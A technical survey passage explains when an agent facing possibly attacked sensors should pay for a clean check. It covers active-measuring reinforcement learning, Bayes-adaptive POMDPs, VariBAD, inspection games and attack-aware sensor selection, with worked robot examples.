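A check goes out of date if the attack status can change. Suppose the robot with a perfect check faces the same choice at every step, an attack starts with probability 1 per cent per step, and an attack in progress stops with the same probability. Just after a check clears the sensor, the robot's belief in an attack is zero. After n steps without further evidence, it is ½(1 − 0.98ⁿ), which first exceeds 0.1 at the twelfth step. Under the myopic rule, the robot then checks again.

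An agent that knew these probabilities exactly would still need to check. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by comparing hidden rewards with hidden states. An agent that is penalised for observing rewards can eventually stop observing them, because its estimate of the average reward becomes accurate. But a state that changes at random remains uncertain even to an agent with a perfect model of how it changes.

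### When checking changes the situation

The theorem about the optimal policy assumes that the agent's choice of sensor does not affect how the attack status evolves. This is reasonable for a fault that comes and goes by itself, but much less so for an attacker who can see the agent checking and may respond by pausing, attacking more often or moving to another sensor. A check that looks worthwhile for the present decision may then make later decisions worse, so the myopic interval is no longer a safe minimum.

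Gao and colleagues model measurements that have side effects. They have no attacker in mind. Their main example is a phone app that encourages people to walk and can send them a survey about how committed they are to being active. The answers help the app decide when to send a suggestion, but too many surveys make people less engaged. Suppose the hidden state is u and the agent's belief about it is b. Let V₁ be the value of continuing after a measurement, including its side effects, and V₀ the value of continuing without them. The advantage of measuring is then:

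E[V₁(u) − V₀(u)] + (E[V₀(u)] − V₀(b))

The bracketed part is what the agent gains by knowing u when it chooses its next action, and like any value of information, it is never negative. The first part is the later effect of measuring, which can be negative. In the two-place example at p = 0.3, a perfect check reduces the robot's loss by 3 but adds 1 for the check itself, so the robot should still check if the side effects add less than 2 to its later losses. If checking deters the attacker, the first part is positive, and the check may be worth making even when it would not change the next action.

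An algorithm that learns when to measure the hidden state by sending a survey ran in 42 simulated environments, each built from one participant's data from a trial of the app. When surveys did no harm, it did nearly as well as always sending them. When surveys did slight harm and the hidden state mattered enough to the choice of action, it clearly beat both always and never sending them. With somewhat greater harm, never sending surveys did best, partly because the algorithm first had to learn that they were harmful.

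The policy of never measuring did much worse in a version where the app's free observations no longer carried information about the hidden state. An attacker who corrupts an agent's ordinary sensors similarly removes free information, which makes a check more valuable.

### Paying to see the state

*Act-Then-Measure* (Krale, Simão and Jansen, 2023) studies a model in which an agent chooses an action at each step and decides whether to pay a cost c to see the resulting state exactly. The measurement is a clean source of information, but the model has no attacker, and an agent that does not measure gets an empty observation instead of a false one.

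Finding the best policy in this model is hard, because each action affects how uncertain the agent will be later. The act-then-measure heuristic splits the problem in two. The agent first chooses its action as if it were going to learn the true state for free straight afterwards. It then considers the uncertainty that the action will really leave and decides whether a measurement is worth c, using what they call the measuring value:

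MV = −c + γ Σₛ b′(s) [maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_b)]

The belief b′ is the agent's prediction of the next state, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and a_b is the best single action for an agent that knows only b′. The sum is the value of information for the next decision. In the paper's example, the next state is s₀ with probability 0.8 and s₁ with probability 0.2, and each state has a different correct action, worth 1. An agent that does not measure chooses the action for s₀ and receives 0.8 on average. An agent that measures receives 1 − c, where c is the cost of measuring, so measuring is worthwhile when c is below 0.2.

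To test learning algorithms, Krale and colleagues turned this into a small task in which the agent can return to the start from the bad state and try again, but then incurs the measurement cost again. An agent that measures on every attempt needs 1.25 measurements on average, which lowers the break-even cost from 0.2 to 0.16. At a cost of 0.05, their algorithms made about 1.3 measurements per episode and earned 0.93 to 0.94, close to the best possible. At higher costs, all the algorithms they tested stopped measuring too early.

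An older algorithm, AMRL-Q, learned never to measure, whatever the measurement cost c. After each action, it used the same outcome to update its estimates for that action with and without a measurement, but subtracted c in the measured case, so measuring always looked worse. A measurement is useful because it lets the agent take a different action afterwards, and an algorithm that does not represent this effect on later actions cannot learn that measuring is worthwhile.

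Another test used a small frozen lake with holes in it, where each move had an even chance of carrying the agent two cells instead of one. The better version of the paper's algorithm measured 2.65 times per episode and scored 0.75 after deductions for measuring. Two rival algorithms that had stopped measuring scored about 0.4. On a more slippery lake, none of the algorithms scored more than 0.04.

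The heuristic's weakness is that it chooses an action before accounting for the cost of measuring. A robot might have one route along a wall, where it always knows its position, and a slightly shorter one across open ground, where it would need a position check at every step. The heuristic would choose the open ground. Krale and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most the cost of measuring at every step. With c at 0.05 and the discount factor at 0.95, as in the frozen lake, this bound is 1 over an endless episode, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. The bound is more useful when the measurement cost is very small compared with what is at stake.

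### Why a pessimistic planner may check less

All these calculations need a probability for each state, and a defender rarely has a good estimate of how likely an attack is. Planners often use a range of probabilities instead and plan for the worst value in it. Krale, Simão and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty* that such a planner can check less often when the range is wide, although one might expect it to check more.

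In their example the agent ends up in an unlucky state with probability p and otherwise in a lucky one. It can then take a safe action worth 0, or a risky action worth 1 in the lucky state and −1 in the unlucky one. It can find out which state it is in for 0.2. If it knows p, it has three options:

- It can take the risky action without looking, which earns 1 − 2p on average.
- It can take the safe action without looking, which earns 0.
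- It can look first and take the risky action only in the lucky state, which earns 1 − p − 0.2.

Looking is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If an agent knows only that p is at most 0.9, it plans for the worst case, p = 0.9, where looking would earn −0.1, so it takes the safe action without looking. If p is really 0.5, it has given up an expected 0.3. An agent that knew p was at most 0.6 would have looked. The wider range makes the agent act as if p were 0.9, and checking has little value when the answer is nearly certain.

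Pessimism makes an agent check too little only when it can fall back on an action that is safe in the worst-case state. Another of their examples has no such action. The two states require different actions, and the right one earns 0.8 in one state and 1 in the other, while the wrong one earns nothing. If the agent looks, the worst case is that it is always in the poorer state, where it earns 0.8 minus the cost of looking. If it doesn't look, the worst case is an unpredictable mixture of the two states, in which it earns only 0.44. A worst-case planner should therefore look if the cost is below about 0.36.

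In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that under several plausible decision rules, Good's result about free information does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are ranges instead of single probabilities. Some of these agents would turn down free information, whereas the agent in the lucky-and-unlucky example rejects only information that it has to pay for.

Krale and colleagues think the planner's caution makes sense in security settings, where an agent may have to treat its environment as hostile. Whether it does depends on what the range of probabilities represents. If an attacker chooses p to harm the agent as much as possible, planning for the worst value is appropriate. But if the range is wide only because the defender does not know whether an attacker exists, nobody is choosing p, and the agent may be needlessly rejecting low-cost checks.

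Their remedy is *measurement leniency*. The agent still chooses its actions for the worst case, but it may make extra measurements if they look worthwhile in a less pessimistic model, such as one that uses the middle of each range. The extra measurements can reduce its worst-case return by at most c per step, discounted over time.

The test used a winding maze. A safe move took the agent one or two cells forward with equal probability, and a risky move took it three cells forward with probability 0.6 and otherwise left it in place. The risky move was faster on average, but not under the worst-case probabilities when the range of possible probabilities was wide. When the planners were given the correct range and the maze used the worst-case probabilities, two lenient planners did slightly worse than the stricter ones at high uncertainty. When the planners planned for a much harsher maze than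 the actual one, those two did better than the stricter ones because their extra measurements let them exploit the easier conditions.

In a larger simulation, a drone flew down a windy corridor and could take an exact position reading in exchange for a penalty. Leniency made no significant difference here. With or without it, planners that accounted for how measuring affects the worst case reached the goal more often than two simpler planners, but they took more readings. After the penalties were subtracted, they still beat the simpler planner that used average probabilities, but did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the one that used worst-case probabilities. In both simulations, the researchers fixed the worst-case probabilities as if the agent could always see its state, so the probabilities were never adjusted to exploit an agent's choice not to measure.

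## Planning checks ahead under uncertainty about the attacker

The robot that loses 10 points for going to the wrong place and 1 point for a perfect check should not check before a single choice if it gives an attack a probability of only 0.05, because following its sensor loses only 0.5 points on average. Suppose instead that it has five such choices, and that its sensor is attacked for all of them or for none. Without a check, it loses 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points on average. If it checks before the first choice, it learns whether its sensor is always right or always wrong, makes all five choices correctly and loses only 1 point. If it waits until the second choice to check, it loses 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points on average.

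A myopic rule never makes this check. The sensor's readings carry no information about the attack status, so the robot's belief stays at 0.05, and at each of the five choices the benefit of 0.5 falls short of the 1 needed to justify the check. A robot that plans ahead adds up the benefit over every choice the check will improve. With n choices left and a belief p below one half, an immediate check is worthwhile if 10pn is greater than 1. The belief must therefore exceed 0.1 for one choice, 0.02 for five and 0.002 for fifty.

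The example assumes that later losses count as much as early ones, that the robot never finds out whether a choice was right, and that it can reverse the readings of a sensor it knows to be under attack. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Five choices, starting belief 0.05 | Never check | Check before the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| The robot sees whether each choice was right | 0.5 | 1.0 |
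| An attacked sensor names a place at random | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| The attack status flips with probability 0.01 between choices | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| The attack status is independent from one choice to the next | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With the random sensor, the check has to reveal the attack status as well as the right place, and a robot that discovers an attack has to check again before each remaining choice. This removes most of the advantage of checking early. The rest disappears when the attack status is independent each time, because the result of a check is then out of date by the next choice.

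### Making the belief part of the state

To plan like this in a larger problem, the agent needs a model in which the environment itself is unknown. Richard Bellman studied such problems in 1961 as adaptive control processes, and Feldbaum introduced a related theory the same year, which control engineers call dual control. The usual model today is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the agent sees the true state but does not know the transition probabilities. It keeps a belief about them and plans as if that belief were part of the state.

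Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, describe a standard version in which the belief consists of counts. The count φ(s, a, s′) is the number of times action a has led from state s to state s′, plus a starting number that expresses the agent's prior. If the counts for two possible results are 3 and 1, the agent expects the first result with probability 3/4. If that result occurs again, the counts become 4 and 1 and the probability rises to 4/5. The state and the counts together form a *hyperstate*, and the value of the best policy satisfies this Bellman equation:

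V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, φ) V(s′, φ′) ]

P(s′ | s, a, φ) is the transition probability estimated from the counts φ, and φ′ is φ with one added to the count for the transition that just occurred. Because the value on the right depends on φ′, it includes the benefit of what the agent learns, so the designer does not have to add a bonus for curiosity. The agent explores exactly when better knowledge should bring in enough reward later.

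In the robot's case, the hyperstate is just the number of choices left, n, and the belief p. Its smallest expected loss is:

L(n, p) = min{ 10 × min(p, 1 − p) + L(n − 1, p), 1 }

The first option is to choose without checking and keep the same belief. The second is to check, which adds a loss of 1 but removes all later losses. At p = 0.05, the formula gives 0.5 when one choice is left and 1 when more are left. With two choices left, the options are equally good, and with three or more, the robot should check at once.

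Most problems are far too large for this calculation. There are infinitely many hyperstates, and the number the agent can reach grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. *EUBRL* (2025), which presents a method that uses the agent's uncertainty about its model to direct exploration, describes a common shortcut in which the agent plans as if its current belief would never change, takes a step, updates the belief and plans again. This makes planning much easier, but the plan ignores what the agent would learn from an early check. On its own, the shortcut would have the robot skip the check and lose 2.5.

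### Learning how far to trust a sensor

An agent under attack does not see the true state, so it needs a version of the model for hidden states. *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) provides one by adding a second set of counts, ψ, for how often each observation occurs in each state after each action. The agent then holds a joint belief over the current state s, how the world responds to actions (φ) and how observations reflect the state (ψ).

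The model can represent whether a sensor is under attack through ψ. The counts for an uncompromised sensor are high for readings that match the state, while those for a reversed sensor are high for readings that contradict it. The agent can start with both hypotheses and give the reversed sensor a small probability. A check is then an action whose observations have reliable counts under either hypothesis.

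The belief is harder to update than before because the agent does not know which state it is in, and therefore which count to raise. Every possible sequence of states implies its own set of counts, so a world with two states can produce 2,048 combinations to track after ten steps. Ross and colleagues therefore kept only a few combinations and searched a few steps ahead from the current belief.

This was tested on a standard problem in which an agent must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one of them, and can listen before it decides. Listening gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time, but the agent's starting counts implied an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. The agent's estimate and its return both improved over 100 episodes. Keeping the two most probable combinations worked well, while sampling 64 at random did much worse.

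In another test, a robot on a small board earned 10 points for sampling a good rock and lost 10 for sampling a bad one. It could first examine a rock from a distance with a sensor of unknown accuracy. Ross and colleagues found that after about 50 episodes, a robot that started with a vague prior did as well as one that knew the true accuracies. With a strong prior that the sensor's error rate was 1 in 17, the robot took about 80 episodes to do as well, and it did badly in the early ones. An agent that trusts a sensor too much at first would be similarly slow to recognise an attack.

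Neither test included an attacker, and one could exploit a weakness that did little harm in the tests. Ross and colleagues note that when several models fit the data equally well, the agent may never find out which is true, but any of them is good enough for predicting future observations. An agent under attack, however, also has to act. When both places are equally likely, a normal sensor and a reversed one produce the same pattern of readings but call for opposite choices. The priors in these tests favoured sensors that are right more often than wrong, which is reasonable for ordinary instruments but does not protect against an attacker who reverses one.

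A clean reading can settle the question. In the original rock problem, the sensor was perfect when the robot stood on the rock, although the robot had to learn this. When the researchers made the sensor err at every distance, even on the rock, the robot earned less reward and learned more slowly as the error rate rose towards 7.5 per cent. Ross and colleagues also mention a 2005 method by Jaulmes and colleagues in which the agent could ask an oracle for the true state. The agent chose its questions by rules of thumb, without calculating the value of each answer.

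### VariBAD

*Posterior sampling* is a popular way to avoid planning over beliefs. The agent draws one possible environment at random according to its belief, acts as if that environment were the real one, updates its belief and draws again. This works poorly for deciding when to check, because whichever hypothesis the robot draws, it acts as if it knew the attack status for certain and so never checks. It also reverses an honest sensor whenever it draws "attack" by mistake. It is wrong with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 per choice and loses 4.75 on average over five choices, compared with 2.5 for following the sensor every time.

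VariBAD, the method that Franzmeyer and colleagues suggested for information gathering, trains neural networks to approximate the full Bayes-adaptive policy. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, introduced it, and Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues (2021), in *VariBAD*, tested it more widely. It needs a collection of related training tasks, whose frequencies act as the prior. Training repeats these steps:

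1. The training program draws a task without telling the agent which one, and the agent acts in it under its current policy.
2. After each step, a network called the encoder reads the history of states, actions and rewards so far. It outputs a belief about the task, in the form of a mean and a variance for each number in a short list m. The numbers have no fixed meaning in advance.
3. Another network, the decoder, receives a sample of m and predicts the states and rewards of the whole run, including steps that come after the history the encoder has read. Its errors train both networks.
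4. The policy network receives the current state and the belief, including the variances, and learns by reinforcement to earn as much as possible over the whole run.

The encoder and decoder maximise the following quantity at each time t, where hₜ is the history up to then and q is the encoder's belief:

E[log p(whole run | m)] − KL( q(m | hₜ) ‖ q(m | hₜ₋₁) )

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises the encoder for changing its belief more than the new evidence justifies. Because the decoder also has to predict the future, the belief must contain information about parts of the environment that the agent has not seen. After training, the designer discards the decoder and freezes the other networks. The agent then adapts only by feeding each new step to the encoder, so it does not need to plan or retrain.

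Zintgraf and colleagues compared VariBAD with posterior sampling on a grid of 25 cells with an invisible goal. The agent returned to the start after each 15-step episode, while the goal stayed in the same cell. The Bayes-optimal policy searched the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, performed as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. VariBAD did so from the third episode. Posterior sampling repeatedly picked a cell and walked straight to it, and needed six episodes to reach the same performance.

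Another experiment is closer to the problem of attack status because it had only two possible tasks. A simulated cheetah had to run either forwards or backwards without being told which. VariBAD inferred the direction within the first episode, but the cheetah received an informative reward at every step. An agent that cannot observe its rewards while in use would lack that information.

### A proposal for training against many attackers

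Nobody appears to have published a test of VariBAD or a similar method in which an agent faces a range of attackers and can give up some reward to consult a clean source. The following design is therefore a proposal.

The designer would treat each attacker as a separate task. The tasks might include an attacker who shifts every reading by a constant, one who lies at random, one who lies only near hazards and one who maintains a consistent illusion, along with many runs with no attacker. At each step the agent could obtain a true reading of the state for a reward penalty of c, as in the model of Krale and colleagues. The encoder would take as input the displayed observations, the agent's actions and the results of any checks, but not the rewards. The decoder could still learn to predict rewards and true states, because the simulator provides them during training and the agent does not need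 the decoder afterwards.

The encoder in Zintgraf and colleagues' method relies on the hidden task staying fixed during a run. Under attack, the true state is also hidden and changes at every step, so the encoder would have to be changed to track it along with the attacker's identity. The training runs would also have to be long enough for the agent to benefit from checking. In the robot example, an agent trained only on single choices would learn never to check, even if it later had to make fifty choices against the same attacker.

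A fair test would use attackers that were absent from training and compare the agent with one that never checks, one that follows a myopic rule, and one that makes the same number of checks at random times. The last comparison is needed to tell whether the agent has learned when to check, because clean readings might improve its results whatever their timing.

Parts of this design already exist. In *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, Nam, Fleming and Brunskill studied agents that learn in an unknown environment and can either accept a lower reward to see the true state or act without looking. No attacker falsifies their observations. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a study of drones avoiding collisions, describes an alternative method that treats each strength of attack as a separate training task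 and looks for a starting policy that can adapt to a new attack after a few rounds of further training. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that methods of this type do not directly account for the need to explore before adapting, and exploring is the purpose of a check. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), whose 800 adaptation runs Belaire and colleagues criticised, also lets the agent adapt to an unknown or changing attacker.

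More recent Bayes-adaptive methods might make the proposal easier to carry out. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) reports that earlier deep-learning methods often fail to learn distinct representations of different tasks, and proposes a simpler task model to fix this. That failure would matter a great deal here, because an agent whose encoder confuses two attackers will also confuse the responses to them. *VariBASed* (2026) combines a learned belief with a search through simulated futures. Such an agent could in principle reconsider its checks without retraining when the penalty for checking changes.

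### Attackers outside the prior

The strongest assumption in all these methods is that the prior includes the real attacker. Ross and colleagues state that, for their counts, the belief converges on the truth if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it and the data can distinguish it from the alternatives.

The robot example shows what happens when the condition fails. The robot considers only two hypotheses, that the sensor is always right and that it is always wrong. Suppose the real attacker makes the sensor wrong at random half the time. There is an even chance that the sensor will be right when the robot checks it. The robot will then conclude that the sensor is always right, and will lose 20 points on average over the remaining four choices. If the robot had instead split its 5 per cent suspicion equally between a sensor that is always wrong and one that is randomly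 wrong, the same result would have left it with a 1.3 per cent suspicion of the randomly wrong sensor. That would be too little to justify another check before the last four choices, but it could justify one in a longer task.

Misjudging the probability of attack is often less serious than failing to consider a type of attacker. If the robot has five choices to make, it should check at the start, regardless of whether it puts the probability of attack at 3 per cent or 30 per cent. The longer an agent expects to rely on a sensor, the less its decision to check depends on the exact prior.

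Zintgraf and colleagues warn that in unfamiliar tasks, VariBAD's beliefs are likely to be wrong and its policy may be unable to interpret them. They suggest keeping the decoder and treating large prediction errors as a sign that the task is unfamiliar. This could expose a clumsy new attacker, but the false observations in an illusory attack are as predictable as real ones, so the agent would also have to compare its predictions with clean readings to detect that kind of attack.

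*Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents adapt better to unfamiliar tasks when they learn which tasks resemble one another. Illusory attacks are difficult for this approach too, because the observations the agent sees look most like those it would see with no attack. The agent would again need to include clean readings in the comparison.

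### When finding out is dangerous

A Bayes-adaptive agent trains at length in simulation beforehand and can then adapt from one step to the next. But it may still have to act before it knows much, and it can choose a dangerous way to learn.

If the robot can see the results of its actions, for example, it minimises its expected loss by not checking. It follows the sensor once and finds out from the outcome whether there is an attack. The expected loss from this is 0.5, half that of a check, but the robot has a 5 per cent chance of going to the wrong place. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but a car near a cliff should not test its position sensor this way. The designer has to make the loss for such errors large enough to prevent the test, or forbid it directly.

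A check may also be risky, as when a car slows down on a motorway to take a better look. Suppose each check could cause an accident that loses the robot 100 points. In the original five-choice example, the robot should still check if the probability of an accident is below 1.5 per cent. If the model leaves out this risk, the agent will check too often, mostly at the beginning, when its beliefs are least reliable.

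*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) replaces the sum of rewards with the probability of satisfying a formal rule. A designer could write a rule such as "reach the goal and never enter the lava", which would stop the agent from accepting a small chance of disaster to save time. The agent still computes this probability from its belief, so the result is no more reliable than the prior.

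### Attackers who learn

In *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and How (2019) raise the more basic objection that the Bayes-adaptive POMDP implicitly assumes the unknown model is fixed, or at least changes more slowly than the agent learns. An opponent who is also learning will probably violate this assumption.

Estimates based on counts are especially slow to change. Suppose an agent has seen 99 correct readings from a sensor and 1 wrong one, and the attacker then starts to lie every time. Even if clean readings expose every lie, the agent's estimate of the error rate is only 10 per cent after 10 lies and reaches one half only after 98.

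A designer can deal with some kinds of change by treating attack status as part of the changing state instead of a fixed property of the sensor. The unknown parameters are then the rates at which attacks start and stop. If these rates are low, an early check remains worthwhile, as in the robot example with a 1 per cent chance of switching. Krale and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their worst-case planners, where nature may pick new transition probabilities at every step, so what the agent learns about the probabilities at one step doesn't help it predict them at the next. They note that an agent should measure more freely when its measurements also improve its model, a benefit that their basic planner ignores.

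A Bayesian model can include even an attacker that learns, if its learning method is fixed. The agent would need a belief about which method the attacker uses and what it has learned so far, including about the agent. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) notes that with several agents, Bayesian reinforcement learning must also maintain a belief about the other agents' policies. Shen and How discuss models in which each agent reasons about the other's beliefs and preferences. They conclude that considering every possibility would take too much computation, but a short list may leave out the real opponent.

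Their alternative is to train against a range of simulated opponents and make the agent's behaviour harder to predict. The agent has to find out whether an approaching person is hostile, and nobody alters its sensors. Each simulated hostile opponent balances pursuing its goal against imitating a harmless person. One parameter controls how rationally it pursues the goal, and another controls how much it imitates. The agent updates its belief using the average of these opponents, and training rewards it for becoming more certain and for acting less predictably. In simulation, the trained agent was more robust than a standard planner against an opponent that adapted to the agent.

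Shen and How also considered solving the problem as a game in which each side plays its best response to the other. This approach needs no explicit model of the opponent's behaviour, but it assumes the opponent is fully rational and ignores whatever the defender knows about likely attackers. They expect it to perform worse than a policy that uses an opponent model if the model is reasonably accurate, and better if the model is badly wrong. Unpredictability also helps an agent that is penalised for checking, because an attacker who knows that the robot checks only before its first choice can leave the first reading alone and falsify the other four, for a total loss of 41 points.

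## When the attacker reacts to being checked

If the robot checked before every one of its five choices, it would lose only 5 points, because no deception could get through. The attacker would then have no reason to attack, and the robot would lose points on checks that find nothing. But if it stopped checking, the attacks would start again.

Inspection games model this circular situation. The field began with arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*) and now also covers auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

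### A small inspection game

Suppose the defender decides whether to check and the attacker decides whether to deceive, each without knowing the other's choice. A check exposes and undoes any deception, but it subtracts 1 from the defender's payoff.

| | Attacker deceives | Attacker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks | Defender loses 1, attacker loses 5 | Defender loses 1, attacker gets 0 |
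| Defender does not check | Defender loses 10, attacker gains 10 | Both get 0 |

Whichever pair of actions the attacker and defender choose, one of them would do better by switching. The only stable arrangement is a Nash equilibrium in which both choose their actions at random, at rates such that neither can gain by changing its own behaviour.

Let p be the probability that the defender checks. An attacker who deceives gets 10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p on average, and one who does nothing gets 0. These payoffs are equal when p is 2/3, so the attacker would always deceive if p were lower and never if it were higher.

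Let q be the probability that the attacker deceives. The defender loses 1 if it checks and 10q on average if it does not, so when q is 1/10 it is indifferent and loses 1 on average either way. About 0.67 of this loss comes from checking. The other 0.33 comes from deceptions that get through, which happen in 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/30 of cases, with the defender losing 10 each time. The attacker gains nothing on average.

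More generally, if the attacker gains G from a successful deception and loses L from a failed one, the defender checks with probability G/(G + L). If the defender loses c by checking and D from a successful deception, the attacker deceives with probability c/D. Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's stakes. Doubling the attacker's penalty L to 10 lowers the checking rate to 1/2 but changes neither the attack rate nor the defender's average loss. Halving c halves the attack rate and the defender's average loss, and leaves the checking rate at 2/3.

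An attack rate of 1/10 is also the lower threshold at which a perfect check becomes worthwhile against a fixed attacker with the same stakes. An attacker who reacts keeps the rate at this threshold. If the attacker is present in 30 per cent of cases, it can deceive in a third of them and the overall rate is still 1/10. If it is present in only 5 per cent of cases, the overall rate stays below 1/10 even if it always deceives. The defender then never checks, the attacker always deceives, and the average loss is 0.5.

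### Committing to a checking rate

In equilibrium, the defender loses as much as if it checked every time. It can do better by committing in advance to checking at a rate slightly above 2/3, provided the attacker knows about the commitment and believes it. The attacker's best reply is then never to deceive, and the defender loses about 0.67. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*.

A commitment to checking is hard to keep, because once the attacks stop, every check looks like a waste. A software agent could commit by running a fixed program that decides at random when to check, as long as its owner does not switch the checks off to save money.

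The designer also has to guess how much the attacker gains from a success, and checking somewhat too often loses much less than checking slightly too rarely. An attacker who gains 50 instead of 10 will keep deceiving until the checking rate reaches 50/55, or 91 per cent. Against that attacker, a designer who checks at a rate of 2/3 loses 0.67 on checks and 3.33 on deceptions, 4 in total. Checking at a rate of 80 per cent would lose 0.8 and deter any attacker who gains less than 20.

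Commitment is also central to an economic model in Townsend's (1979) *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In the model, one party knows its own income, and the other can learn it only through a costly audit. One application is a loan to a firm. In the best contract with a fixed audit rule, the firm pays a set amount without an audit unless it reports that its income is too low. The lender then audits the firm, which pays less. The lender doesn't need to audit high reports because a firm has no reason to exaggerate its income.

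An agent could skip many checks, but only if its designer knows what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a robot to fall through a weak bridge, the robot only needs to check readings that show the bridge is safe. But an attacker who just wants to delay the robot could then report every bridge as unsafe without being caught.

Townsend also showed that auditing at random can leave both parties better off than auditing by a fixed rule. These results assume that the contract sets the audit policy in advance. Hvide and Leite (2007), in *Optimal Debt Contracts under Costly Enforcement*, studied a version in which the contract cannot do this. Lenders are then sometimes lenient, and some borrowers default strategically. In the small game, deception persists for a similar reason when the defender cannot commit.

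### Free attempts and visible checks

If the attacker loses nothing when a deception fails, it might as well always try. The formula G/(G + L) then gives a checking rate of 1, and the defender loses 1 every time. Commitment no longer helps, because the attacker will deceive at any checking rate below 1. An anonymous attacker that can try again may have almost nothing to lose.

The defender also has to check every time if the attacker can see a check coming, because otherwise the attacker will deceive it whenever there is no check. With a checking rate of 2/3, the defender loses an average of 0.67 per case on checks and 3.33 on deception (10 in each unchecked case), a total of 4. The checks never find any deception, so a designer who looked only at their results might conclude that there was no attacker and reduce the checking rate further.

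| Situation | Checking rate | Attack rate | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 2/3 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Defender commits to just over 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Failed deceptions cost the attacker nothing | 1 | 1/10 or more | 1 |
| Attacker sees checks coming, defender always checks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker sees checks coming, defender checks 2/3 of the time | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4 |

Something like this may have happened on public transport in Munich. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, worked out that if the fare is f and the fine is b, inspectors should check a fraction f/b of passengers. If each check costs e, a fraction e/b of passengers will then travel without paying, and the fines will exactly cover the cost of the inspections. The actual checking rate roughly matched the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only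 about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors in time, and partly because inspectors do not allow enough for differences in when and how often people travel.

An agent can avoid warning the attacker by waiting until a reading arrives before deciding whether to check it. The attacker then has to choose what to display before it can know whether a check will follow.

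### Choosing sensors when the attacker moves last

In these games the defender's only decision is whether to check. Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies Under Reactive Sensor Attacks*, study a defender who also has to reach a goal. Each step of their game runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses an action and a set of sensors to query.
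2. The world moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action.
3. The attacker, who sees the true state and both of the defender's choices, jams some of the sensors.
4. The defender receives the remaining readings and updates its belief.

Each sensor covers certain states and reports whether the current state is one of them. A jammed sensor gives no reading, and the defender knows which sensors the attacker has jammed. The attacker can therefore hide information but not falsify it. Queries carry no penalty, but the defender can choose only one set of sensors from a list of permitted sets.

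The defender *wins with probability one* if its strategy reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever the attacker does and however many steps it takes. For example, someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads wins with probability one, although no fixed number of tosses guarantees heads.

The defender's belief is a set B of states it might be in, like the set of candidate cells in the corridor example, and it changes as follows:

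B′ = Post(B, a) ∩ Obs(s′, σ, β)

Post(B, a) contains every state that action a could lead to from a state in B. Obs(s′, σ, β) contains every state consistent with the readings when the true state is s′, the defender queries the sensors in σ, and the attacker jams those in β. Since jamming only hides readings, the true state always remains in B. If the attacker could falsify readings, the true state could drop out of B and the guarantee would no longer hold.

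The algorithm of Udupa and colleagues finds a winning strategy by working with pairs (s, B) of a true state and a belief. It first discards the pairs from which the attacker could, with some probability, keep the defender from the goal even if the defender saw everything. It then calls a choice of action and query safe if it cannot lead to a discarded pair, whichever state in B is the true one and whatever the attacker jams. The algorithm also discards any pair from which no safe choice gives the defender a chance of reaching the goal. Each removal can make other choices unsafe, so the algorithm repeats the process until there are no more pairs to discard.

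From any remaining pair, the defender picks at random among all the safe choices, giving each a nonzero probability. It has to randomise because the choice that makes progress may depend on the true state, which it cannot see. A wrong pick delays the defender but never takes it out of the winning region, and eventually it makes enough right picks in a row to reach the goal.

The number of possible beliefs doubles with every extra state. Udupa and colleagues show that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time of any algorithm that solves it grows exponentially in the worst case.

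The worked example has eight states. From the starting state, the only available action leads at random to state 0, 1, 2 or 7. One action reaches the goal from state 1, but from state 2 or 7 it leads to a trap with no way out. Of the relevant sensors, A covers states 0 and 1, B covers 1 and 2, C covers 0 and 2, and E covers 2 and 7. The table shows which queries work as a first step.

| Sensors queried | No attack | Attacker can jam B or E | Attacker can jam any one sensor |
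|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Works | Works | Fails |
| A and C | Works | Works | Fails |
| B and E | Works | Fails | Fails |
| B alone | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Without an attack, querying any of the three permitted pairs of sensors identifies the state. If the attacker can jam B or E, the defender should no longer query those two together, because in state 2 the attacker would jam E, and the reading from B would fit both state 1 and state 2. If the attacker can jam any one sensor, every permitted query fails. After a query of A and B, the attacker jams A in state 1, leaving states 1 and 2 as candidates. After a query of A and C, the attacker jams A in state 7, leaving states 1 and 7. The defender then has no strategy that wins with probability one from this starting state.

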